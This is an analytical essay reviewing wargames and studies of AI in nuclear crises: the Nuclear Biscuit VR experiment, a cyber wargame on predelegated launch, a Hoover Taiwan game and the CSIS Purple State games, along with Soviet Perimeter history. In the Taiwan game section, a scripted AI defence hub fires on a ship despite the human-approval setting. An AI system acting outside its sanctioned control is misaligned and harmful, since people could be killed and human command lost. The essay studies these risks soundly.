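AI could give the president more time to decide by shortening the stages before and after the decision. Faster assessment would let the briefing start earlier, and faster transmission of the order would let the president choose later. Major General Ty Neuman of the US Air Force, quoted by TWZ, wants AI to find the fastest and most secure route for an order. In the table's land-based case, saving two minutes on assessment and two on transmission would increase the president's time from 15 minutes to 19.

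General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave a different example. He wanted to be able to give a president options for carrying out an action within a couple of minutes of being asked, instead of a couple of hours. That would help most in a slower crisis, when the president wants something outside the existing plans. A launch-on-warning decision does not require hours of planning, because the options are already in the briefcase that a military aide carries.

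AI could also use up the president's time. Advisers might ask what data the system used, whether an attacker had corrupted it, or why it disagreed with a radar. Neuman himself says a human must stay in the loop because the output is only as good as the data. If software saves three minutes of assessment and the advisers spend four minutes questioning it, the president has one minute less to decide.

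Extra time is most valuable when it brings new evidence. In the earlier example of a grave crisis, an alarm meant a 95 per cent chance of attack. If an independent, equally accurate radar then detected nothing, the chance would fall to about 17 per cent. Waiting for that radar could prevent a catastrophe, but spending five more minutes on the same satellite data might change nothing.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

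The Nuclear Biscuit put participants under a real time limit. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg designed it and named it after the card that carries the president's authentication codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington and collected data from September to December 2021.

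Borger (2021) described the virtual-reality experience in the Guardian article *'15 minutes to save the world'*. The player sits in the Oval Office until a siren sounds and a military officer leads the way to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, with high confidence that they are heading for the United States and most likely for its missile silos. The attack would kill an estimated two million Americans. Meanwhile, a secret service officer talks about evacuation by helicopter, and the national security adviser is stuck in traffic.

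A general then points to a digital clock, which showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds when Borger looked. If it reaches zero without a decision, the general warns, the country will lose its whole force of land-based missiles. The aide lays out three options:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | Missile silos, major submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
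| Full-scale strike on nuclear forces | A fuller range of nuclear forces | 10 to 25 million |
| Widest strike | Also leaders and industries that sustain the war | 30 to 45 million |

Kütt said in December 2021 that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three options and that very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later summary of an interview with Weiner, Riles writes that two-thirds of participants launched, even when they heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false, but does not say how many people that was. The two statements may cover different groups of participants or count some choices differently.

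Borger's own decision shows that such choices can be hard to classify. Borger asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning and learned that nobody could be sure. Borger rejected all three options and ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed and confirmed that the attack was real. This was an order to retaliate, but it avoided the risk of launching over a false alarm.

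No AI system appears in Borger's account or in the project's own description. The study therefore shows how people decide with human briefers and a short deadline, and researchers could compare its results with those from a version that included an AI adviser.

The research doesn't show how much the deadline itself mattered. An abstract from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes one experiment and two controlled observations and concludes that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally, but it doesn't mention comparing longer and shorter deadlines. Participants also faced a siren, conflicting voices and pressure from aides, one of whom asked Borger how a president who failed to respond could face the country. Under those pressures, some might have launched even with an hour to think.

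Weiner did observe one way a deadline could matter, as some people seemed to pick an option just to end the experience. Participants also wished they knew more but felt they had to decide anyway.

The list of options probably affected the result too, since none of the three written options was to hold fire. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a separate survey experiment by Weiner in which more people declined to launch when the list included holding fire. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Part of the Nuclear Biscuit's high launch rate may therefore come from how the aide presented the decision.

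A related survey, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), asked people to choose between continuing a ground war against Iran and a nuclear strike. When the only nuclear option would kill two million civilians, 27.6 per cent supported it. After the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40 per cent. Among people who had seen the smaller strike first, adding the larger one barely changed total support (31.6 to 32.2 per cent). The respondents faced no incoming missiles, but the result matters for software that drafts options quickly, because adding a smaller strike to the list might make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons.

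The Nuclear Biscuit's participants were not presidents, and each decided without the full conference that would normally advise a president. However, the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision, so participants who had never practised it may resemble real presidents in that respect.

The project also had a political purpose. Its main sponsor, Global Zero, campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons. Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* reports Weiner's hope that the simulation would raise awareness of the dangers of current American policy as well as help researchers understand behaviour. The team also showed it to politicians and, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*, to more than 30 senior congressional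 staff. Those demonstrations were obviously useful for persuading people, so it would be wrong to treat them as further tests.

Other researchers may be able to check the results of *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), because Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of participants' actions and of the interviews afterwards, due for release on 1 December 2025. Researchers could use them to count how many participants asked about a false alarm and to see whether those who did were more likely to wait.

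### Real clocks and rounds of play

Most tabletop exercises have no comparable countdown. Suppose a round represents two days of a crisis and takes 90 minutes to play. Story time then passes 32 times faster than real time, so the president's 15 minutes would last 28 seconds. Organisers usually have to pause the story so that players can discuss a missile warning. If the players talk for an hour, they have four times as long as the leader they represent.

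The discussion in a tabletop exercise ends when the schedule requires it, so its length is weak evidence of how long the decision would take in a crisis. The long debates over drones in On the Radar and the BOUNDAR(ies) advisers' questions about testing and data were sensible, but they could easily take up all the time a president has to decide. A group that rejects an AI warning after an hour of such questions might accept the same warning with only five minutes to decide.

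If a facilitator announces that missiles will land in 15 minutes but doesn't enforce the deadline, players will talk about time pressure and may become more cautious or more aggressive because they know they are supposed to feel it. But they can still finish an argument, ask for the briefing to be repeated and hear from everyone at the table.

Players explain less of their reasoning when a short deadline is enforced, so organisers could run the early crisis in ordinary rounds, switch to real time when the warning arrives, and interview the players afterwards. They should also record when each adviser first speaks, when anyone questions the AI, and when the group settles on its choice. These times would show whether using the AI saved the group time or took up meeting time.

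Participants in Tao's experiment had an AI adviser and an actual time limit, but the limit was one minute and 45 seconds per crisis for every group, so the experiment cannot show whether more time would have reduced their reliance on the AI. The West Point cadets had either seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft, and that difference is too small to show how ten extra minutes would affect a president's decision.

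None of these nuclear exercises gave some players more time than others to consider the same warning. A direct test could give each group either five or 15 minutes, with or without an AI assessment. If the assessment raised the launch rate much more at five minutes than at 15, that would be good evidence that the shorter deadline made people rely on the AI.

### Would AI give leaders time to wait?

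McDermott (2026), a political scientist, argues that new weapons, including those that use AI, increase time pressure and the risk of misperception. Shanahan thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits, and warns that leaders in a real crisis may have no time to ask how AI shaped their intelligence. AI could also shorten decisions by helping a rival track a country's submarines or mobile missile launchers. The country's leaders might then no longer be confident that those forces would survive, and would feel more pressure to fire early.

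*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) puts part of this argument in a formal model. In the model, stress and bias increase errors, more decision time reduces them, and modern military systems shorten that time. But the benefit of extra time is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence for it.

The opposing argument is that AI could detect danger sooner and describe it more clearly, leaving leaders more time to check or to do nothing. Shanahan acknowledges that better early warning could be stabilising. The largest gain might come before any launch, if software noticed unusual preparations days ahead and leaders used the time to talk to the rival. But a forecast of attack also gives leaders time to strike first, and some participants in Tao's experiment chose to do so when given the option.

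Clearer warning could help officers recognise a false alarm quickly, so that they might never need to wake the president. But a president who received a clear and correct warning would have less reason to wait for confirmation and might launch sooner. The Nuclear Biscuit could not test the first effect, because its participants played the president, who hears of a warning only after officers have decided to pass it on.

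Exercises offer some support for the worry about haste. Many people in the Nuclear Biscuit launched under a deadline, and Tao found that an AI recommendation could increase launches under a different deadline. Neither result shows that AI shortened the time to decide. The evidence that AI could help officials wait is even weaker. Officials in On the Radar approved an AI analysis tool, but the exercise did not test whether it would have that effect. In the Nuclear Biscuit, most participants launched even after hearing that the warning might be false, which suggests that better information alone may not be enough to prevent a launch.

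Leaders could gain time by deciding in advance not to launch until a detonation confirms the attack, but they would risk losing their silo-based missiles. Some Chinese and European experts want to slow AI-assisted decisions. A government that fears its leader will not have time to decide may instead delegate launch authority so that its forces can respond without the leader's order.

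## Automated alert and delegated launch authority

A government can tie its forces more closely to its warning system by delegating launch authority, raising the forces' alert level, planning to launch on warning, or building equipment that releases the weapons automatically.

### From raised alert to automatic release

Raising the alert level makes nuclear forces harder to destroy and quicker to fire. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a reference book on Russia's nuclear forces, lists steps Russia could take in a crisis. Mobile missiles would leave their bases, submarines would put to sea, crews would load nuclear weapons onto bombers, and reserve command centres would start operating. These steps don't authorise anyone to fire, but a rival may see them as preparation for an attack.

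Under launch on warning, the leader still decides whether to launch, but based on the warning alone. The Soviet Union made the warning a technical condition of launch. According to the chapter, the leader could order a launch only after the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal, which normally required satellites to detect the missiles and radars to confirm them. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would have had to order officers to generate the signal by hand. This made it harder for a leader to start a nuclear war alone, but a convincing false alarm would have removed that obstacle.

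Predelegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, writes that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. It applied when they had lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes similar conditions for Russia, where command centres can launch with their own codes if they have lost contact with the leader, instruments have recorded nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and the leader gave permission earlier in the crisis.

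Automatic release can use the same conditions as delegated launch authority, but equipment checks them and sends the order, so no person is there to notice if the readings look odd.

| Arrangement | What leaders do in advance | What a warning then does | Who can still prevent a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised alert | Disperse and arm the forces | Informs the leader | The leader |
| Launch on warning | Prepare to fire before impact | Gives the leader minutes to choose | The leader |
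| Predelegation | Authorise commanders under stated conditions | Helps commanders judge whether the conditions hold | The commanders |
| Automatic release | Switch the system on | Triggers the launch | Anyone able to switch it off in time |

Governments do not have to adopt these in order. One that has ruled out launch on warning might still predelegate authority so that its forces could retaliate after an attack destroyed the capital.

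### What Perimeter does, and what remains in dispute

Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to get a launch order to the missiles after an American strike had destroyed the leadership and normal communications. Its command rockets broadcast the order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

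That part of the system worked in a test. On 13 November 1984, in Blair's account, the Soviet general staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it from space to an intercontinental missile, which flew to Kamchatka in the Soviet Far East.

Former Soviet officials disagree about what would have started the launch sequence in a war. Blair, who interviewed designers and operators of the system, describes an almost fully automatic version. Once the general staff had activated the radio station, its instruments would generate the launch order after detecting a break in communications and nearby nuclear explosions. A small team would still have had to carry out some mechanical procedures.

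Two interviews in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon, contradict each other about whether the Soviet Union built an automatic trigger for its command rockets. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets without anyone pushing a button. He added that the system was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who claimed to have designed the sensor trigger with subordinates, told Hines that the head of the general staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and that nobody ever built it into the system. Both records come from notes rather than tapes, so a misunderstanding is possible. Korobushin may have been describing the design rather than the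 system the Soviet Union finally deployed.

The other testimony is split in the same way. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes General Andrian Danilevich as saying that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but found them "too dangerous and unreliable". Several other interviewees said that the automatic trigger was in place, for use only in crises. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of a Wired article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), the final decision falls to one person in a hidden bunker.

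*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes another design, in which leaders would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack and the rockets would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. Planners rejected the design because they might not have been able to stop the launch. The chapter concludes that the Soviet Union, "by all indications", never deployed an automatic version, and that the rockets now need a human order from a command centre.

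That is probably the best reading, though according to the chapter, almost no information about Russian command and control is public. The chapter also draws heavily on a later book by Blair, so it is not a fully independent check. An Interfax report translated in *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* says that Russia has modernised Perimeter, but a modernised system could have either kind of trigger.

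The risk from a false alarm depends on what triggered Perimeter. If the trigger required nuclear explosions, a false missile track might prompt leaders to switch the system on but could not make it launch. If the system launched when a timer ran out, a false alarm could end in a launch if the order to stop failed to get through. Both designs needed only sensors, a clock and fixed rules, not AI.

### A wargame about compromised nuclear command

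No published exercise has offered players a modern version of Perimeter, but some players in a wargame about cyber attacks proposed something like it unprompted. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the game with 580 people in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020 and reported it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They held sessions at universities, military colleges and an American nuclear weapons laboratory, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online.

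*Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes the players as former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, but the full group was much more mixed. About 56 per cent were senior professionals and 18 per cent were students or at entry level, while 16 per cent identified themselves as nuclear experts.

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region, takes over the region and hints at using nuclear weapons. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario and ticked their choices on a list of 16 actions. No one played Other State, and the organisers did not tell teams the results of their decisions, so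 every team faced the same second scenario.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group learned that it had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear attacks for an unknown time. A second learned that Other State had the same weapon against them, and that it was unclear how to fix the vulnerability. A third received both pieces of information, and the fourth received neither. The researchers made the weapon stronger than a real one would probably be, so that if it had little effect on players, a weaker one could be expected to have even less.

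| What the team had | Went on nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and 81 per cent went on nuclear alert. The teams with only a vulnerability in their command systems used no nuclear weapons and were the least likely to go on alert in the second scenario. Some of their players explained that they doubted their weapons would work. Many scholars had expected a country with this vulnerability to strike early, before it lost the ability to do so.

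The percentages for nuclear use correspond to about five of the 24 teams with only an exploit and three of the 26 with both an exploit and a vulnerability. None of the 47 teams without an exploit used nuclear weapons. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all eight teams would be among the 50 with an exploit is about 0.4 per cent, so the exploit very probably mattered. The difference between five teams and three is too small to show that also having a vulnerability made teams more careful.

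Schneider and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used almost the same cautious wording, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. In that scenario, 43 plans discussed disabling the rival's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyber attack, and about half of those combined it with strikes by other forces.

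### Why vulnerable teams gave up control

Many teams responded to the vulnerability by predelegating or even automating the use of nuclear weapons. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would let lower-level commanders retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and would tell Other State so. A third wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

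The list of 16 actions included nuclear alert and nuclear attack but not predelegation or automation, so teams had to think of these themselves and write them in. But the article gives no count beyond "many", does not separate predelegation from automation, and does not report how often teams without a vulnerability did the same. All the plans it quotes come from vulnerable teams, which is consistent with the vulnerability having caused these choices but does not establish that it did. The researchers have published their data, so others could try to count the cases.

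A threat to retaliate depends on an order reaching the forces. If a rival can block the order, the threat may fail even if every missile is intact. A leader who delegates launch authority beforehand no longer needs that connection, so fear of losing control of the forces becomes a reason to delegate. These plans are also compatible with the restraint the teams showed, because a team can be unwilling to strike first and still want to be sure it can strike back.

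Giving commanders launch authority in advance, known as predelegation, increases the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis carries a 1 in 50 chance of nuclear attack and that a cyber attack would block the leader's order to retaliate half the time. In 1 crisis out of 100, predelegation would then allow retaliation that would otherwise fail. Suppose also that ten commanders receive the authority, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it wrongly during the crisis. A mistaken launch would then also occur in about 1 crisis out of 100. Retaliation would not save the people killed in the attack, so the main benefit of predelegation is deterrence. In this example, it would have to prevent half of all attacks just to offset the mistaken launches.

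The condition that triggers a launch can make this worse. Commanders ordered to retaliate for an attack on the command system would have to distinguish such an attack from an ordinary breakdown while unable to reach headquarters. Other teams chose cyber attacks on nuclear command partly because they considered them less escalatory than other options. If one of them had faced a team that had given such orders, its cyber attack could have met that team's condition for a nuclear launch.

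Some teams also wanted to give up control as a signal. In the Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) recounts how Horowitz applied this idea to the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy might have told the Soviets that American ships would fire automatically on any vessel that crossed the blockade, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. In survey experiments reported in *Out of the Loop Again*, British members of parliament and the public gave some support to the idea that automated nuclear threats are more credible. Such a threat works only if the rival knows about it, yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

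A more defensible reason to delegate is that leaders who are sure their forces will retaliate have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Perimeter's designers also intended its timer to let leaders cancel in case of a false alarm. But leaders can get some of the same assurance by making communications harder to cut. Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with fewer central hubs and more routes for sending orders, which would also make an attacker less confident. Horowitz judges that states confident they can retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

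The game is only indirect evidence about AI. The researchers varied cyber vulnerability, and no team received a machine's warning or an offer of an AI launch system. When players wrote "dead hand" or "autonomous", they did not have to say what the system would detect or how often it would be wrong. They never saw a commander or a machine launch by mistake, because the organisers did not play out the plans. An AI warning system could cause a similar fear of losing control if a rival might have corrupted its data, but testing this would need a different experiment.

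### An AI defence system in the Taiwan Strait

In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, ran a game in Washington that did offer players an AI system. Schneider directs the institution's wargaming programme. This account of the game comes from Keating, who took part along with congressional staff and China specialists.

The players took the roles of vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising President Xi Jinping in a crisis over Taiwan set in May 2026. A naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. It had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. If that figure means it correctly identified 95 of every 100 ships and aircraft, it would misidentify about ten in an area with 200.

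Keating's group switched the system on but required a human to give the final order to fire. All the groups kept it in this human-in-the-loop mode, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the story, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some of the people on board. The organisers had written the malfunction into the script, so it is not evidence about how often such safeguards fail. But it did confront players with a possibility their choice had not covered, that the setting requiring human approval is part of the machine and can break.

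In Anderson, Keating and Patja's podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (2026), Keating explains both parts of the group's decision. The players had a strong incentive to pass some of the mental work to a machine because so many ships were nearby and the rules for using force were unclear. But they saw handing over control as an escalation in itself. These reasons are one player's impression, since the participants could not be quoted, and Keating does not say how many groups there were.

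### Why the players chose differently

Players were willing to delegate nuclear retaliation but insisted on approving each shot from a ship, partly because the threats they faced were different. In the Taiwan game, asking a human would have delayed a shot by a few seconds, and a ship might have been lost as a result. In the cyber game, the rival could block the national leader's order, so requiring that leader's approval would have preserved the weakness that worried the players.

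The weapons would also be used at different times. The naval system would make decisions as soon as players switched it on, among the ships of a country with which China was not yet at war, so any error could start the fighting. Most of the nuclear plans delegated authority only for use after an attack, when players may have felt they had less to lose. This limit makes delegation look safer than it is, because a commander or sensor must still correctly identify that an attack has happened.

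Predelegation is compatible with human-in-the-loop control, since a submarine captain with authority to retaliate is still a human who decides. Some of the teams that delegated may have objected to a machine firing as strongly as the players in Washington did. The article does not separate the two choices, so readers cannot tell from it how many teams wanted automation.

The organisers also presented the choice differently. In the Taiwan game they explicitly offered a cautious middle setting, which policy specialists who had come to discuss the dangers of AI were likely to choose. The cyber teams had to devise their own solution to a problem described in their briefing as having no clear fix. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of team the same options, including sturdier communications, predelegation to a human commander and automatic release, and vary only whether the rival could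 cut the leader off.

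## What players assume about the rival's AI

When a government raises its alert level or sends out more surveillance aircraft, it changes what its rival's warning system detects. If the rival uses AI to interpret the change, leaders have to guess how software they have never seen will classify their actions. In its Purple State games, held in early 2023, CSIS tested whether knowing more about a rival's AI changes players' decisions.

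The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They represented Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The players had to deter Purple State without setting off a wider war.

CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Their briefing packets differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI. The informed group learned how extensive that AI was compared with Green State's. The uninformed group knew that Purple State had military AI but not how much its leaders and forces relied on it. Neither group had an AI system to advise it, so the games cannot show whether players trust machines too much or too little.

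### From a maritime dispute to strikes on warning radars

In the first round, each player chose three responses to the dispute from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, which CSIS ranked from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most forceful).

Purple State then fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State. Half got through, killing up to 20 Orange State personnel and four Green State advisers. Each player recommended a military response from a menu of 24 and chose which part of Purple State's "battle network" to attack. A battle network consists of sensors, communications, data processing, decision-makers and weapons. Players also rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation.

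In the third round, Purple State launched large conventional strikes on both countries. It hit Green State's intelligence satellites and major early-warning radars, its main bomber bases, and ports that supported its submarines. Green State lost 10 per cent of its air and naval forces, and Purple State said it might use nuclear weapons if Green State attacked again. A real president would urgently want to know whether the damaged warning system could still detect a nuclear attack. But CSIS gave players no missile warning to judge. It asked them only how to respond to the strikes and how risky their response was.

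| Measure | Informed group | Uninformed group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of response, round 1 | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| Average force of response, round 1 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Choices at level 1, round 1 | 10 | 4 | No separate test reported |
| Choices at level 3, round 1 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | No separate test reported |
| Preferred part of the network to attack | Decision-making and processing | Weapons | No |
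| Nuclear risk, round 2 | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
| Nuclear risk, round 3 | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| Conventional response, round 3 | Limited strikes | More forceful strikes | Yes |

A difference is usually called statistically significant if one at least as large would occur by chance alone less than 5 per cent of the time.

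CSIS interprets the level 1 choices as weak signals, mostly diplomatic and intelligence measures, and the level 3 choices as probes of Purple State's abilities and resolve. Informed players may only have varied more, although this interpretation makes them sound gentler. If the two groups' averages were nearly equal, the informed group's other choices must have been stronger than the uninformed group's to balance its extra level 1 choices.

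The percentages imply about 39 recorded choices in the informed group and 38 in the other, or 77 in total, but 29 players choosing three options each would have made 87. CSIS does not explain the difference.

### How players imagined the rival's software

Both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple State but saw a danger in it. Informed players worried that Purple State's AI-assisted warning system might not be able to tell a show of resolve from preparations for attack. They expected direct talks with Purple State's leaders to reduce this risk. Uninformed players wanted the extra surveillance partly to find out whether Purple State was using AI that might misinterpret them. Some thought Purple State might respond by deploying its own forces to avoid seeming to lag behind. The uninformed players accepted the risk that the surveillance itself would provoke a reaction, and combined it with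 mediation and with moving ships and aircraft away from Purple State.

CSIS argues for less worry because software that learns from past data, in which countries often increase surveillance and rarely go to war, should treat extra surveillance as routine. The same low prior probability of an attack makes most alarms on a quiet day false. But a system that nearly always predicted peace would be useless for warning, and engineers who feared missing an attack would adjust it to give rare dangers more weight. The past data may also be a poor guide to a crisis. Jensen, who directs the CSIS lab that ran the games, told the US Senate in *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI* that crises are by definition outliers, which makes them hard to analyse statistically.

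Informed players also thought that an AI-enabled network would detect weak signals, so a small step might be enough to show restraint. This works only if the software detects the step and classifies it correctly, and someone in Purple State's government believes the result. A withdrawn patrol ship could look like a conciliatory gesture, a routine rotation or a move out of missile range. The same players doubted that the software could interpret extra surveillance correctly, so they seem to have trusted it more to detect actions than to infer the intentions behind them.

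When the shooting started, informed players considered attacking the decision-making part of the network. They hoped to slow the crisis down, give people time to respond and prevent Purple State from retaliating at machine speed. Some ideas involved deceiving the AI tools that advised its leaders. But this deception may also cause the leaders to misjudge an offer to stop fighting, and if they discover it, they may no longer believe a true report that Green State is holding back.

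The informed group was more hesitant to attack data processing. Large data centres often share sites with energy and telecommunications equipment, so attacking them could kill civilians and look like an attack on the country's population. CSIS says both that processing was one of this group's preferred targets and that its players wanted to limit attacks on it, which suggests that the players disagreed or changed their minds.

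Uninformed players preferred to attack weapons. Destroying a missile battery would visibly reduce Purple State's ability to retaliate, but they could not tell what an attack on its decision-making would achieve. Some also worried that if they cut Purple State's communications, its AI models would lack new information and could give even worse advice. For example, if the link were cut after Purple State's software reported that Green State's bombers had left their bases, the software might still show them as dispersed after they returned. Purple State's leaders might then prepare for an attack that Green State had called off.

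CSIS concludes that an attacker who blinds a nuclear-armed rival risks triggering an automatic response like the one the Soviet Union designed Perimeter to provide. Jensen expects the side that updates its models faster to gain an advantage in war, and data centres to become prime targets. Cutting off a rival's data is a common military aim and may help win a conventional battle, but it may also leave the rival's nuclear commanders with outdated information.

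Nobody could check these beliefs in the games because CSIS had fixed Purple State's moves in advance. No warning system actually misinterpreted the surveillance, and no model gave worse advice after losing its data. The discussions show which dangers experienced people think of, but not whether they accurately predict how a rival's software would behave.

### What 29 players can show

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. For a comparison of two averages, researchers measure the effect, d, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about this many independent players:

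n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

With 29 players, n is about 14.5, which gives a d of about 1.04. The formula is slightly optimistic for small groups. A table from a Cambridge research unit, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*, gives the following requirements:

| Difference between groups (standard deviations) | Players needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 15 |
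| 1.0 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 64 |

The CSIS games could therefore usually detect a difference between the two groups only if it was a little over one standard deviation or more. If players' nuclear-risk ratings had a standard deviation of one point on the six-point scale, the groups' averages would have had to differ by more than a point, roughly the difference between expecting limited conventional retaliation and expecting strikes on nuclear forces. The games would have missed a true difference of half a point about three times in four. Even if both groups had given the same average rating, the true difference could plausibly have been as large as three-quarters of a point in either direction.

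The risk scale makes small differences even harder to detect. CSIS asked how likely a response was to trigger nuclear escalation, but most of the answer options described events of increasing severity, from a limited conventional clash to a nuclear attack on civilians. A player who thought a large nuclear attack was possible but very unlikely had no clear number to choose.

These calculations assume that players answered independently, but the players talked to each other. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in each cluster and r is the correlation between their answers. If CSIS used four rooms of about seven players and r was 0.1, the multiplier would be 1.6. The 29 players would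 then provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the games would usually detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

The three choices each player made in the first round are not independent either. If all 77 choices had been independent, a difference at least as large as that between 36 and 60 per cent would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If each player's choices had a correlation of 0.2, it would occur about 7 per cent of the time, before allowing for discussion in the rooms. Level 3 was also one of six levels, and comparing more levels makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance. The difference in weak signals, 10 against 4, would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time even if every choice had been independent.

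Similar caution applies to the one significant difference, which appeared in the third round. CSIS reports at least six statistical comparisons. If knowledge of Purple State's AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). Naqvi and colleagues add that significant results from studies with low power are more likely to be false and, when they are real, tend to exaggerate the effect.

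The games' long menus were also a weakness. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) point out in *Wargames as Data* that, all else being equal, a game with more options needs more players. They describe an earlier game on cyber escalation, by Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, that also used a fictional state, a scripted rival and varied briefing packets but had more than 250 participants.

### Whether AI is inherently escalatory

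CSIS concludes that its results count against the view that AI is "inherently escalatory". If AI were, the informed and uninformed groups should have used different levels of force, but in the first round they did not. The players also kept looking for diplomatic solutions. CSIS writes that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that the greater risk is probably in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis.

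The comparison cannot support the first of these claims. Purple State had AI in both groups, so the games varied only what players knew about it. If a rival's AI made every player more aggressive by the same amount, the two groups would still look alike. To test the claim, CSIS would have needed a group whose rival had no AI.

CSIS also argues that AI did not create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. The players described the start of one, since they wanted more surveillance and feared that Purple State would feel threatened by it. But a security dilemma also depends on the rival's reaction, and Purple State was going to escalate whatever the players did. The games could therefore show whether players chose aggressive first steps, but not whether cautious steps by both sides would have led to a spiral of escalation.

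CSIS describes Purple State's AI in the informed group as "known and balanced", which suggests that these players learned the two countries' AI was roughly equal. If so, they may have responded more mildly in the third round because the balance of power reassured them, not just because they knew more about Purple State's AI. Players who learned that Purple State was far ahead might have responded more harshly than the uninformed group did.

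Still, the players' explanations give some reason to take the third-round result seriously. Uninformed players wanted to make up for what they did not know, so they argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate", meaning hit Purple State hard enough to persuade it to stop. Informed players talked about signalling to both Purple State's leaders and its algorithms, and about leaving a way out of the conflict. They also talked more about the danger of a limited nuclear strike, so knowledge may have restrained them by making that danger more concrete.

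The fixed script may have exaggerated the effect of not knowing about the rival's AI. Uninformed players made probing moves to learn about Purple State, but its next move did not depend on theirs, so they could learn nothing about its AI from the result. In a real crisis, leaders might learn something from a rival's reaction and be less uncertain by the time the fighting spread.

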